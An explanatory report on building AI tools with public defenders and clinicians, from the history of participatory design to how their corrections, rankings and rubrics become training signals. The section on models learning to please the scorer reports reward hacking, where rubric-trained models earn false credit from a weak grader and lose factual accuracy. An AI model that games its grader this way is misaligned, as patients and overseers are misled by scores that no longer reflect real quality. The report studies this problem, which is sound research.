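# Designing AI tools with public defenders, clinicians and other frontline professionals, and training models on their feedback

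## What it means to involve practitioners in building an AI tool

Frontline professionals, or practitioners, work directly with the people a service is for, as public defenders do with clients, nurses with patients and social workers with families. Organisations that build AI tools for practitioners increasingly ask them to help decide what a tool should do, try out early versions and correct its mistakes. This practice comes from a design tradition about fifty years old. Involvement can range from a two-hour interview to retraining a model on practitioners' corrections.

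The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents people charged with crimes who cannot afford a lawyer, has tried both a ready-made tool and one its own lawyers helped specify. The ready-made tool was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced defenders tested it with 100 queries and found problems in 66% of the answers. Some citations were invented or pointed to the wrong source, some answers missed legal nuance, and others were incomplete or irrelevant.

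The office and a team at Princeton University then built a narrower tool, which searches the office's past appeal briefs (the written arguments lawyers file with a court) and shows the relevant passages. The idea came from the defenders' habit of asking colleagues for an old brief on the same issue when they took on an unfamiliar kind of case. A language model summarises each result, but it doesn't write arguments or supply citations of its own.

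### A tradition from Scandinavian workplaces

In participatory design, or co-design, future users share in decisions about what to build and how. Observing or surveying them is not enough. Some writers distinguish the two terms. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that co-design usually lacks participatory design's political aim of challenging who holds power.

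That aim goes back to the trade unions. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to study computers from the workers' side, and researchers worked with it on this from 1971 to 1973. One result was the technology agreement, a contract between union and employer on how new systems are introduced. The first dates from 1973. A separate programme, run jointly by unions and employers, led to Norway's revised working environment act of 1977. The act required employers to inform workers about planned systems, and stressed training workers and involving them in the design. Similar union projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975–79) and Denmark (DUE, 1977–80). *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) traces this history and points out that the researchers in these projects openly sided with the workers in what they saw as a basic conflict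 with management.

Bargaining over other people's products was not enough, so the next projects tried to design alternatives. The Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated UTOPIA in 1981 to specify software for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the graphic workers to use, so the team made mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, by team members Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, and slides in place of screens. The workers did their ordinary work on the mock-ups and so showed what they needed without having to put it into words. The vendor ran short of money before it had a commercial product, but the method spread.

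A project can also define its users too narrowly. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticize UTOPIA for serving one skilled craft at the expense of others in the same trade, including the women who typed up journalists' copy.

They also list three reasons for involving users: builders learn about the work, users form realistic expectations and resist less, and people have a right to a say in decisions that affect their jobs. The first two are predictions, roughly that the tool will be better and that people will use it, so evidence can support or weaken them. The third is a claim about rights, which would hold even if co-designed tools turned out to be no more accurate than others.

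### Who can change or stop the project

Users can take part in designing a tool without having influence over it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig reserve the word "influence" for users who have power over design decisions, and two Norwegian health projects show the difference.

In the Florence project (1984–87), nurses and system developers each drew up a ranked list of what the computer should do, then met to negotiate. The nurses' first choice was support for the meeting where one shift reports to the next. The developers found this technically dull but accepted the nurses' case for it, and the nurses' own sketch of the screen became the specification. *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2014) compares this project with Sisom, a system that lets sick children report symptoms before they see a doctor. Healthy children stood in for sick ones and produced drawings,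 stories and ideas. The adults then used video recordings to choose among the ideas, with no children present.

Degrees of involvement can be told apart by who can change the project and who can stop it. In consultation, practitioners give their views and the builders decide, as in Sisom. In co-design, practitioners share in the decisions, but usually after someone else has decided that the project will go ahead. Under shared control, practitioners or a body that represents them can also change the project's purpose or refuse the tool. The early union projects sought this kind of control. Bødker and colleagues remember a focus on "struggle, negotiations, veto, laws and agreements". For AI, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) mentions collective bargaining over deployments, and union technology representatives with access to information about how a system allocates and evaluates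 work.

Shared control is rare in the research literature. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model, for instance which features it used or the threshold it used to separate two classes, and none let them decide against using AI. Most of the projects that gathered preferences through interviews, surveys or similar exercises did so only once, and one researcher said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

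A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), shows more participation, but it covers a selected group of projects rather than the whole field. It includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and leaves out those that did no more than user testing. Of its 131 projects, 85 involved participants in defining the problem, 57 in evaluation and only 16 in model training. Participants can also easily lose the power to stop a project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues from three American cases that public agencies can document a consultation while filtering out demands not to deploy.

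### Four routes from a judgement to a system

Whatever authority practitioners have, their judgement can enter a system in four places.

1. The specification, which settles what the tool is for. In New Jersey, the defenders' trial of generated answers helped turn the project towards search.
2. The interface and the prompts, meaning the written instructions that go to a model with each request. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an error-checking tool with its clinicians and rewrote the instructions so that missing vital signs set off a red alert while gaps in the patient's history did so less readily, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.
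3. The test data. New Jersey defenders wrote 194 queries and marked the passages that came back as relevant or irrelevant, which gives researchers a yardstick for any search model.
4. The trained weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Stammbach and colleagues used the office's annotated data to fine-tune a model that ranks passages by relevance, that is, to train an existing model further on a small specialised set.

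A developer who writes "we used practitioner feedback" may mean any of these, and only the fourth changes the model itself. The Nairobi tool used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, unmodified. The clinicians' feedback changed only the instructions and the rules about when to call the model.

A defender who persuades a team to build a search engine instead of a brief-writer has probably changed more than a colleague who labels five hundred passages, so the fourth route isn't necessarily the best. The routes also differ in how much work can be kept when the model changes. Penda can replace GPT-4o with a newer model and keep its instructions, though it would have to check that they still work, and a good test set can be reused across many models. Fine-tuned weights belong to one model, so a team that switches has to train again. The same relevance marks can be used for testing or for training,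 but a fair test needs examples the model hasn't already trained on.

Cost partly explains why so few projects involve practitioners in shaping a model's weights. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) observe that training a foundation model, the large general-purpose model underlying most current tools, can cost more than a billion dollars, which puts it beyond any community-based process. They see more room for participation in systems built on such models, including fine-tuned versions. Even there, someone has to turn a professional's opinion into a signal that a training algorithm can use, sometimes through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the scores people would give.

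### Why public services are a special case

A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion from an AI tool usually has to deal with the failure herself, but when a public defender files a brief with an invented citation, the client's case suffers. The professionals who give feedback on such a tool are not the people most harmed by its errors, so it can satisfy them while failing the people they serve. Those people are also seldom involved in the design. A researcher on a social-welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that the children it affected had no say because the law does not treat them as capable of making decisions.

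Much of what practitioners know is also tacit, meaning they can act on it more easily than they can state it. Defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described learning the temperaments and informal habits of particular judges and prosecutors, which no court opinion records. *The memoirs of two survivors* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig) recounts that the Florence nurses judged their finished system useful but could not fully explain why. Interviews alone will miss this kind of knowledge, but it comes out when people work with a prototype, such as the cardboard printer UTOPIA used for this purpose.

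Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted evidence, such as bank records or warrants that name informants, only on condition that the defence never submits it to an AI system. Cheong and colleagues found that such conditions rule out even automatic transcription. Confidentiality blocks test and training data first, because both require collecting and keeping real cases. It also makes results hard for outsiders to check. The New Jersey office cannot release its annotated collection, so the Princeton team had to build a public counterpart from published briefs and official directives.

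Time may be the tightest limit on involving practitioners. Public defenders in Utah have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each. Cheong and colleagues advertised their interviews widely and wrote personally to more than 150 lawyers, but ended up with 17 participants. Their university does not allow payments to government employees, and many defender offices forbid staff to accept them. Six of the 17 were law professors, who were unusually responsive. Most of the six supervise students in defender offices, so they know the work, but in any project of this kind, the practitioners who find time to help may not be the ones with the heaviest caseloads.

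### What counts as success, and what a trial can show

Asking whether an AI tool works can mean asking at least four things: whether it is accurate, meaning its outputs are correct when experts check them; whether practitioners use it; whether their work improves, with fewer errors or fuller notes, which is a process outcome; and whether the client or patient fares better.

One of these does not guarantee the next, as Penda's experience shows. When its quality staff audited 100 cases from the first version of the tool, they rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and found none unsafe. Clinicians nevertheless used that version in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow its correct advice. Penda redesigned the tool and compared clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits. Korom and colleagues report 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors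 in the group that had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on patients remains uncertain, since so few people in either group were still unwell that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

The last kind of outcome is even harder to measure in public defence, because verdicts and sentences depend on prosecutors, judges and the facts of the case, and can take months or years.

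It is tempting to read the Nairobi result as evidence for co-design, since Penda developed the tool with its clinicians. The study was not set up to show that. Write *C* for the rate of errors with a co-designed tool, *U* for the rate with a comparable tool built without practitioners, and *N* for the rate with no tool. A comparison of the co-designed tool with no tool measures *N* − *C*, which is the sum of two parts:

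*N* − *C* = (*N* − *U*) + (*U* − *C*)

A trial that compares a co-designed tool with no tool measures the combined effect of having a competent tool and involving practitioners in its design. Suppose clinicians make errors in 30 visits out of 100 without a tool and in 24 with the co-designed one. If a competent tool designed without practitioners would have reduced the figure to 25, co-design accounts for one of the six errors avoided. If that tool would have reduced it only to 29, co-design accounts for five. The trial would show a reduction of six in both cases. It would show the same reduction even if involvement had done harm, which would be the case if the other tool would have reduced the figure to below 24.

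Design is also not the only difference between the two groups. Penda worked to get clinicians to use the tool, and the difference in errors grew once it did. The New Jersey comparison has a similar weakness, because NotebookLM and the search tool do different jobs. The defenders' verdict on NotebookLM is weak evidence of how a search engine built without them would have performed.

To isolate the effect of involving practitioners, a study would need to compare two versions of a tool with the same underlying model, budget and staff training. Practitioners would help design only one. Several teams would have to build each version, because a difference between just two teams might only mean that one was better. The effect of a single kind of involvement, such as labeling data, is easier to test. Researchers can train a model with and without practitioners' labels and score both versions on the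 same unseen cases. This shows how the labels affect accuracy, but not whether anyone would use the tool.

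## How a practitioner's judgement becomes a training signal

Suppose a hospital doctor is finishing a discharge summary, the record of a patient's stay, which a language model has drafted from the notes. She changes the dose of a heart drug from 40 milligrams to 20, because the nursing chart gives 20. She adds that the patient's daughter will help with the tablets, which the daughter told her in the corridor. She also shortens "72-year-old" to "72 y.o.", out of habit, and signs.

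The hospital's software now holds two versions of the document. Before the three changes can improve later drafts, developers have to choose which ones the model should learn from, express them as a number that training can raise or lower, and test whether the new model is better than the old one.

### Correcting, ranking, rating and grading

The doctor corrected a draft. The team could also have asked her to choose between two drafts, score one out of ten, or check it against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points.

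| What the clinician does | What the record shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a draft | Which words she changed, and to what | Her reasons, and whether the model had the facts to do better |
| Ranks two drafts | Which one she would rather have | Why, by how much, and whether either is any good |
| Rates one draft | Roughly how good she finds it | Which part cost it marks; her 7 may be a colleague's 5 |
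| Grades against a rubric | Which listed requirements the draft meets | Anything the rubric's writers did not think of |

If a clinician prefers one draft because it mentions a kidney problem that the other omits, training on her ranking keeps the preference but not the reason for it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress a comment, from those that keep a written critique whole to preference training, which reduces it to one number.

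*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives three training signals from each correction a user makes to a model's draft. The corrected text is an example to imitate. The two versions together form a ranking, since the user presumably prefers her own. The third signal is a penalty for the amount of editing, measured by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. These signals can conflict. A busy doctor may fix the dose and leave a muddled paragraph alone, so her version is better than the draft but still a poor example to imitate. Fixing the dose also adds very little to the penalty, even though it is the change that matters most to the patient.

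Corrections made in ordinary work take no extra expert time, and the person making them needs the result herself. Other feedback is slow to collect. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, asked nurse practitioners which of two hospital summaries the patient's records supported better. Ninety comparisons took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each. Judging a single edit took 18 minutes, presumably because they spent most of the time reading the case. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

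### Which corrections a model can learn from

Free corrections need cleaning, though. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial product that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. The sentence about the daughter is one such change. It is true and belongs in the summary, but a model trained to produce it from notes that never mention a daughter learns to make up such details.

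Their remedy is to split each correction into the smallest changes that have a single purpose, then ask whether each change alters clinical content, whether the model's input supports it, and whether most clinicians would make it or it is one person's habit. A program then reverses the unwanted changes and keeps the rest for training. In the example, it keeps the new dose and removes the mention of the daughter. A stricter filter also restores "72-year-old".

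Changes that fail the filter can still be useful outside training. If doctors keep adding who will help the patient at home, the hospital could record that information where the model can read it. This would change the tool's specification but not the model's weights.

### Imitating the corrected text

The simplest way to train on corrections is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the corrected text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training lowers this quantity, the loss, averaged over all the examples:

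loss = −log π(*y*′ | *x*)

*x* is everything the model received, such as the patient's notes, and *y*′ is the corrected text. π is the model, and π(*y*′ | *x*) is the probability that it writes exactly *y*′ when given *x*. Logarithms are natural throughout. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "20", the correct dose, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.69.

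The formula treats the dose and the daughter the same way, and Jeong and colleagues measured the effect. Real edits are confidential, so they built a substitute from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 simulated clinicians' editing by revising the drafts towards the summaries clinicians had actually written.

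Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the notes. One model, Gemma, rose from 0.229 to 0.359 on a score for matching medical terms, while another, Qwen, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. When the team removed unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely stayed faithful. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

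Ten admissions is a small sample, but the automatic scores support the same conclusion. The filter is less reliable than this result suggests. It runs on GPT-5.5, which agreed with experts about three-quarters of the time on whether an edit was clinical and whether the notes supported it. It agreed only 52% of the time on whether an edit was a personal habit, and the experts were unanimous on just 64% of those edits.

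### Turning rankings into scores

A ranking supplies no text to imitate, so developers first convert it into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every draft has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of a clinician preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number *z* into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. A difference of zero between the scores gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives almost 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the doctor chooses A is 0.69. If she chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same results,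 because only the difference matters.

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a score, *r*, for any draft. After training on many comparisons, it can score drafts that no clinician has read, so a few thousand expert judgements can guide millions of training steps. When clinicians give ratings instead of comparisons, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. They can train the reward model to predict each rating by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the clinician's rating.

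### Rewarding good drafts without drifting too far

In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. A reward model is only an approximation, and a model that chases its scores may end up writing strange texts that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training maximises the average, over the drafts the model writes, of

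*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *y* is a draft for input *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π is ten times as likely as π₀ to write a certain draft, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the draft loses 0.23 of its reward.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each draft by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose draft A scores 0.8 higher than draft B, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. With β at 0.8, the best model writes A 2.7 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 3,000 times as often. By picking a small β, a developer can make the model almost always write a draft that clinicians only mildly prefer.

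Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to do without a reward model. If scores determine the best model's probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the scores:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + a term that depends only on *x*

Both drafts answer the same *x*, so the last term cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. That leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from the two models' probabilities, where A is the draft the clinician preferred:

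loss = −log σ(β log[π(A | *x*) / π₀(A | *x*)] − β log[π(B | *x*) / π₀(B | *x*)])

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With β at 0.1, the value inside σ becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

For the discharge summary, A would be the doctor's corrected version and B the model's draft. Ordinary preference data compares two drafts by the same model, whereas here a person wrote part of one. Misra and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry still holds if the odds of users changing B into A rather than A into B equal the odds of an ideal model writing A rather than B. Real doctors may not edit so consistently. In tests on two writing tasks with simulated users, the best approach was to train several models on different signals and then shift towards whichever one the users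 edited least.

### Comparing a group of drafts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can use scores from any source, including a reward model, a rubric or a formula. The model writes several outputs for the same input, and training compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage of output *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for output *i*. Say four drafts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.212. The advantages are therefore about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the tokens of the best draft more likely and those of the worst less likely, while the middle two have almost no effect. Developers usually limit the size of each step and can keep the drift penalty. For a model that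 writes chest X-ray reports, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used groups of eight and a β of 0.01, with automatic scores in place of radiologists' judgements.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that a difference no doctor would notice can change the model as much as a serious one. For example, rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce exactly the same advantages as the four rewards above. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal.

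### Rubrics as rewards

Advice to a worried parent can't simply be marked right or wrong like a maths answer, because it can be accurate but badly explained and missing a vital question. A rubric breaks a practitioner's judgement of that advice into criteria that a program can check. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test for language models that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks each answer against the rubric and assigns the points for the criteria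 it meets.

To use a rubric for training, developers turn the points into a reward between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this version:

*R* = [Σ₊ *w* *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| (1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 if it does not. Σ₊ adds up the criteria that describe something good, Σ₋ those that describe something bad, and the last Σ all of them. For example, the criteria for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −5 for suggesting they take someone else's prescription medicine. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns (10 + 0 + 5) / 20, or 0.75. If it also suggests the medicine, it earns 0.5.

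OpenAI checked the grader against physicians, who gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians to a case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. This rate makes them look more consistent than they are, because 77% of the cases passed, and physicians who usually answer "met" will often agree by chance. On a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic, and the grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 against the physicians. OpenAI put agreement between physicians and agreement between the grader and physicians in the same range, 55% to 75%. The grader is thus about as reliable as a second physician, which is a modest standard for assigning rewards in training.

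Several teams have since trained models on these rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained using GRPO with the physicians' rubrics and 20.4% when fine-tuned to imitate expert answers, so the rubrics were a much more effective training signal on this test.

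Rubrics written by a language model did just as well, at 35.9%, when the model could see a reference answer, but scored 32.0% when it could not. Experts may therefore be able to save time by writing one good answer and letting a model list the criteria. Evidence on grading is less encouraging. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which automatic judges were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones. It also cites a finding that a model inflates scores when it grades with its own rubric.

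All these HealthBench scores come from tests that closely resemble the training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit that grader would also have scored well. Testing on separate conversations doesn't solve this problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly divides HealthBench into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. The test conversations are new to the model, but the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics for both sets.

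### What clinicians contributed to a psychiatric interviewer

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, a large study from October 2026, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues involved clinicians in almost every stage except the one that changed the model's weights. They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to interview psychiatric patients by text, list possible diagnoses and propose a first treatment plan. The model practised on patients played by another language model, and GRPO reinforced its better interviews.

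Clinicians curated the list of conditions and complaints that the team used to generate patients, and designed the template each case followed. Two expert panels agreed on 21 safety risks and 18 relational skills, and the team based 256 deliberately difficult test patients on these. Fifty-four psychiatrists reviewed and revised another 127 test cases. In the main experiment, 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others graded the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview.

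Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, graded every practice interview to produce the training reward. A language model also wrote the 48,243 psychiatric training cases, including the diagnoses and treatments presumed correct, and clinicians did not review them one by one. The reward was three times a clinical score between 0 and 1, minus penalties. The penalty for recommending a treatment dangerous to the patient was 3 points, enough to cancel a perfect clinical score.

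The training worked up to a point. The psychiatrists gave the trained model a higher total score than the untrained one in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews. They rated its list of diagnoses appropriate in 68% of interviews, against 33% for the untrained model. The trained model's treatment recommendations were comprehensive and appropriate in only 47% of interviews. In simulated tests with the difficult patients, it failed to escalate an acute danger in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%.

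The automatic grader favoured the trained model more strongly than the psychiatrists did. On the same 60 pairs of transcripts, it preferred the trained model 55 times, and its grades showed a standardised improvement of 1.48, about twice the 0.71 from the psychiatrists' grades. When a language model also played the patients, the figure rose to 2.11. The improvement was real, but without the psychiatrists' grades the team would have badly overestimated it.

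The study is good evidence that training on a model's grades can teach skills that psychiatrists recognise. Like the Nairobi trial, it can't show what the clinicians' involvement added, because nobody trained a version on cases designed without them.

### When experts disagree

Suppose 100 physicians compare drafts A and B, and 60 prefer A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 thought A slightly better and some chose carelessly, or 60 thought A correct and 40 thought it dangerous. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the preference for A. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the model that maximizes the training objective writes A 98% of the time, even though 40 of the physicians preferred B.

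Excluding unusually harsh or lenient graders barely reduced disagreement in the HealthBench verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case.

Writing fuller scenarios for graders should prevent some disputes. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity made almost no difference, at 13.4%. But fuller scenarios won't prevent most disputes, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

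Developers can also store every physician's verdict instead of a single answer. They could then tell a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians support. Doing this well takes more expert time, because it requires more than the two graders that 94% of HealthBench cases had. A split between two people has no majority. The tool also still has to give patients an answer when physicians disagree.

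### When the model learns to please the scorer

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, including answers the scorer wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with rubrics, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the grading. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the grader accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or credited a point that the answer had only implied. On HealthBench, which was not used in this training, the model's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

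The stronger grader kept false credit between 15% and 21%. Another remedy is to make the grader look for specific evidence. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders giving high marks for information the answer doesn't contain. It combines explicit checks for required content with rubrics that adapt during training, and reports better results on medical tasks than with fixed rubrics.

Better grading cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong grader, then had the three leading models compare its answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

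This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench similarly put 76% of their weight on presence. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, but they did not test this. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). That discourages padding, though a short answer can be just as wrong. Developers can also stop training early. To judge when, they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the same answers with and without the rubric in its instructions, which requires no outside grader. When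 that gap stops closing, real progress on the rubric has usually stopped too. This check does not help with faults the rubric never mentions. No doctor made the final comparison here, so the judges' preference for the untrained model is a language model's opinion.

### When a few experts stand in for a profession

Even 262 physicians are a tiny sample of the world's doctors, and most projects use far fewer. The nurse practitioners who checked the discharge summaries all had hospital backgrounds. The psychiatric study used English conversations and American practice guidelines, but rules on emergency detention and on warning people at risk vary between countries. A model trained on such judgements learns local customs, and the reward does not identify them as local.

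One answer is to write new rubrics for each setting. *ClinConsensus* (2026) does this for Chinese clinical practice, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. Those 75,000 criteria are more than HealthBench has, and they cover one country. A hospital in another country would have to write its own rubrics or borrow existing ones.

Removing personal habits from the data takes fewer resources, but it depends on recognising them. Agreement on which edits were personal was low. Jeong and colleagues also found that two of their three models matched clinicians' summaries better when those edits were left in, so some of the edits classed as habits were apparently good practice.

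The opposite approach is to train the tool on one person's or one department's corrections so that it follows local preferences. Misra and colleagues' method allows for this, though they tested it only on simulated users. The approach suits matters of style, such as writing a patient's age as "72 y.o.", better than matters of treatment. A tool that adapts to each doctor will also learn that doctor's mistakes. She will then make fewer edits, which will look like an improvement in the tool.

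## What public defenders said they wanted from AI

In the United States, the government must provide a lawyer for anyone facing criminal charges who cannot afford one. Some states run a single public defender's office, but California leaves its counties to provide and pay for defence. They spend 56 cents on it for every dollar on prosecution, as the former San Francisco district attorney Chesa Boudin explains in *The nationwide public defense system is at a "breaking point"* (Marketplace, 2026). Washington State used to let a defender take 150 felony cases a year, which left 11 hours for each, based on the state bar's assumption of 1,650 hours of casework a year. A new limit of 47 felony "credits", a weighted count of cases, would raise that to about 35 hours, though the state's supreme court has given local governments ten years to reach it. *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change*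 (Washington State Bar News, 2026) lists body cameras among the reasons the old limit became unworkable. Oregon courts dismissed 1,534 cases in February and March 2026 because the defendants had gone too long without a lawyer, according to the State of Oregon. Chien (2026) reports in *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases* that the Los Angeles County defender announced on 1 December 2026 that it would turn away potentially hundreds of people charged with minor crimes in Long Beach.

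Cheong and colleagues at Princeton asked defenders, who have little time for each case, which tools they would want. Between March 2025 and March 2026 they interviewed 17 participants, four of them in pairs. Five were state public defenders, three were federal public defenders, and one was an investigator on the federal side. Two were private lawyers who take federal court appointments, and six were law professors who used to be defenders. They had between two and more than 40 years of experience. The first version of the study, posted in October 2025, had 14 participants.

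### How the interviews changed the specification

The researchers expected defenders to want AI mainly for legal research and writing. Their recruitment page, Princeton University's *AI for Public Defense*, gives 11 example cases, and every one ends in a question of law, such as whether police chasing a suspect may enter someone else's home. The team also prepared demonstrations of ChatGPT and the AI assistant in Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

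The sample case published with the study has messier facts. Police in Bellevue, Washington, try to stop a Honda with a broken tail light, and the driver pulls over only after a five-minute chase. An officer claims to smell marijuana, and the police search the car without a warrant. They find 50 grams of methamphetamine in 12 bags, a scale and $780 in cash. The driver says the drugs belong to a friend who borrowed the car, and the body-camera recording loses sound at crucial moments of the search. Interviewers asked defenders how they would approach a case like this and which step would take longest. A lawyer cannot properly research whether the search was legal until she has gone through the footage to learn what the officers did.

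Early participants told the team that research and writing were only part of the job, and that AI looked better suited to reviewing evidence. The team widened its questions and sorted defenders' work into five areas: evidence investigation, legal research and writing, client communication, courtroom representation and defence strategy. It used the revised questions to ask participants whether this list matched their work, which areas took the most time, and what they would always want to do themselves.

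As a result, Cheong and colleagues now urge developers to concentrate on evidence, for example by finding key moments in recordings. Participants were consulted and could correct the map of their work, but the researchers decided what to recommend. The team also didn't choose which tool to build based on the interviews. Two of the researchers, Stammbach and Henderson, trace the partnership behind that tool, New Jersey's brief-search tool, to April 2024 or earlier, almost a year before the first interview.

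### What defenders would hand over

Sixteen of the 17 participants wanted AI to help with evidence. Prosecutors hand over police reports, recorded phone calls, documents and many hours of video, often more than a lawyer can get through. One defender had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Lawyers can use the police reports to decide where to look, but the reports can be incomplete or one-sided.

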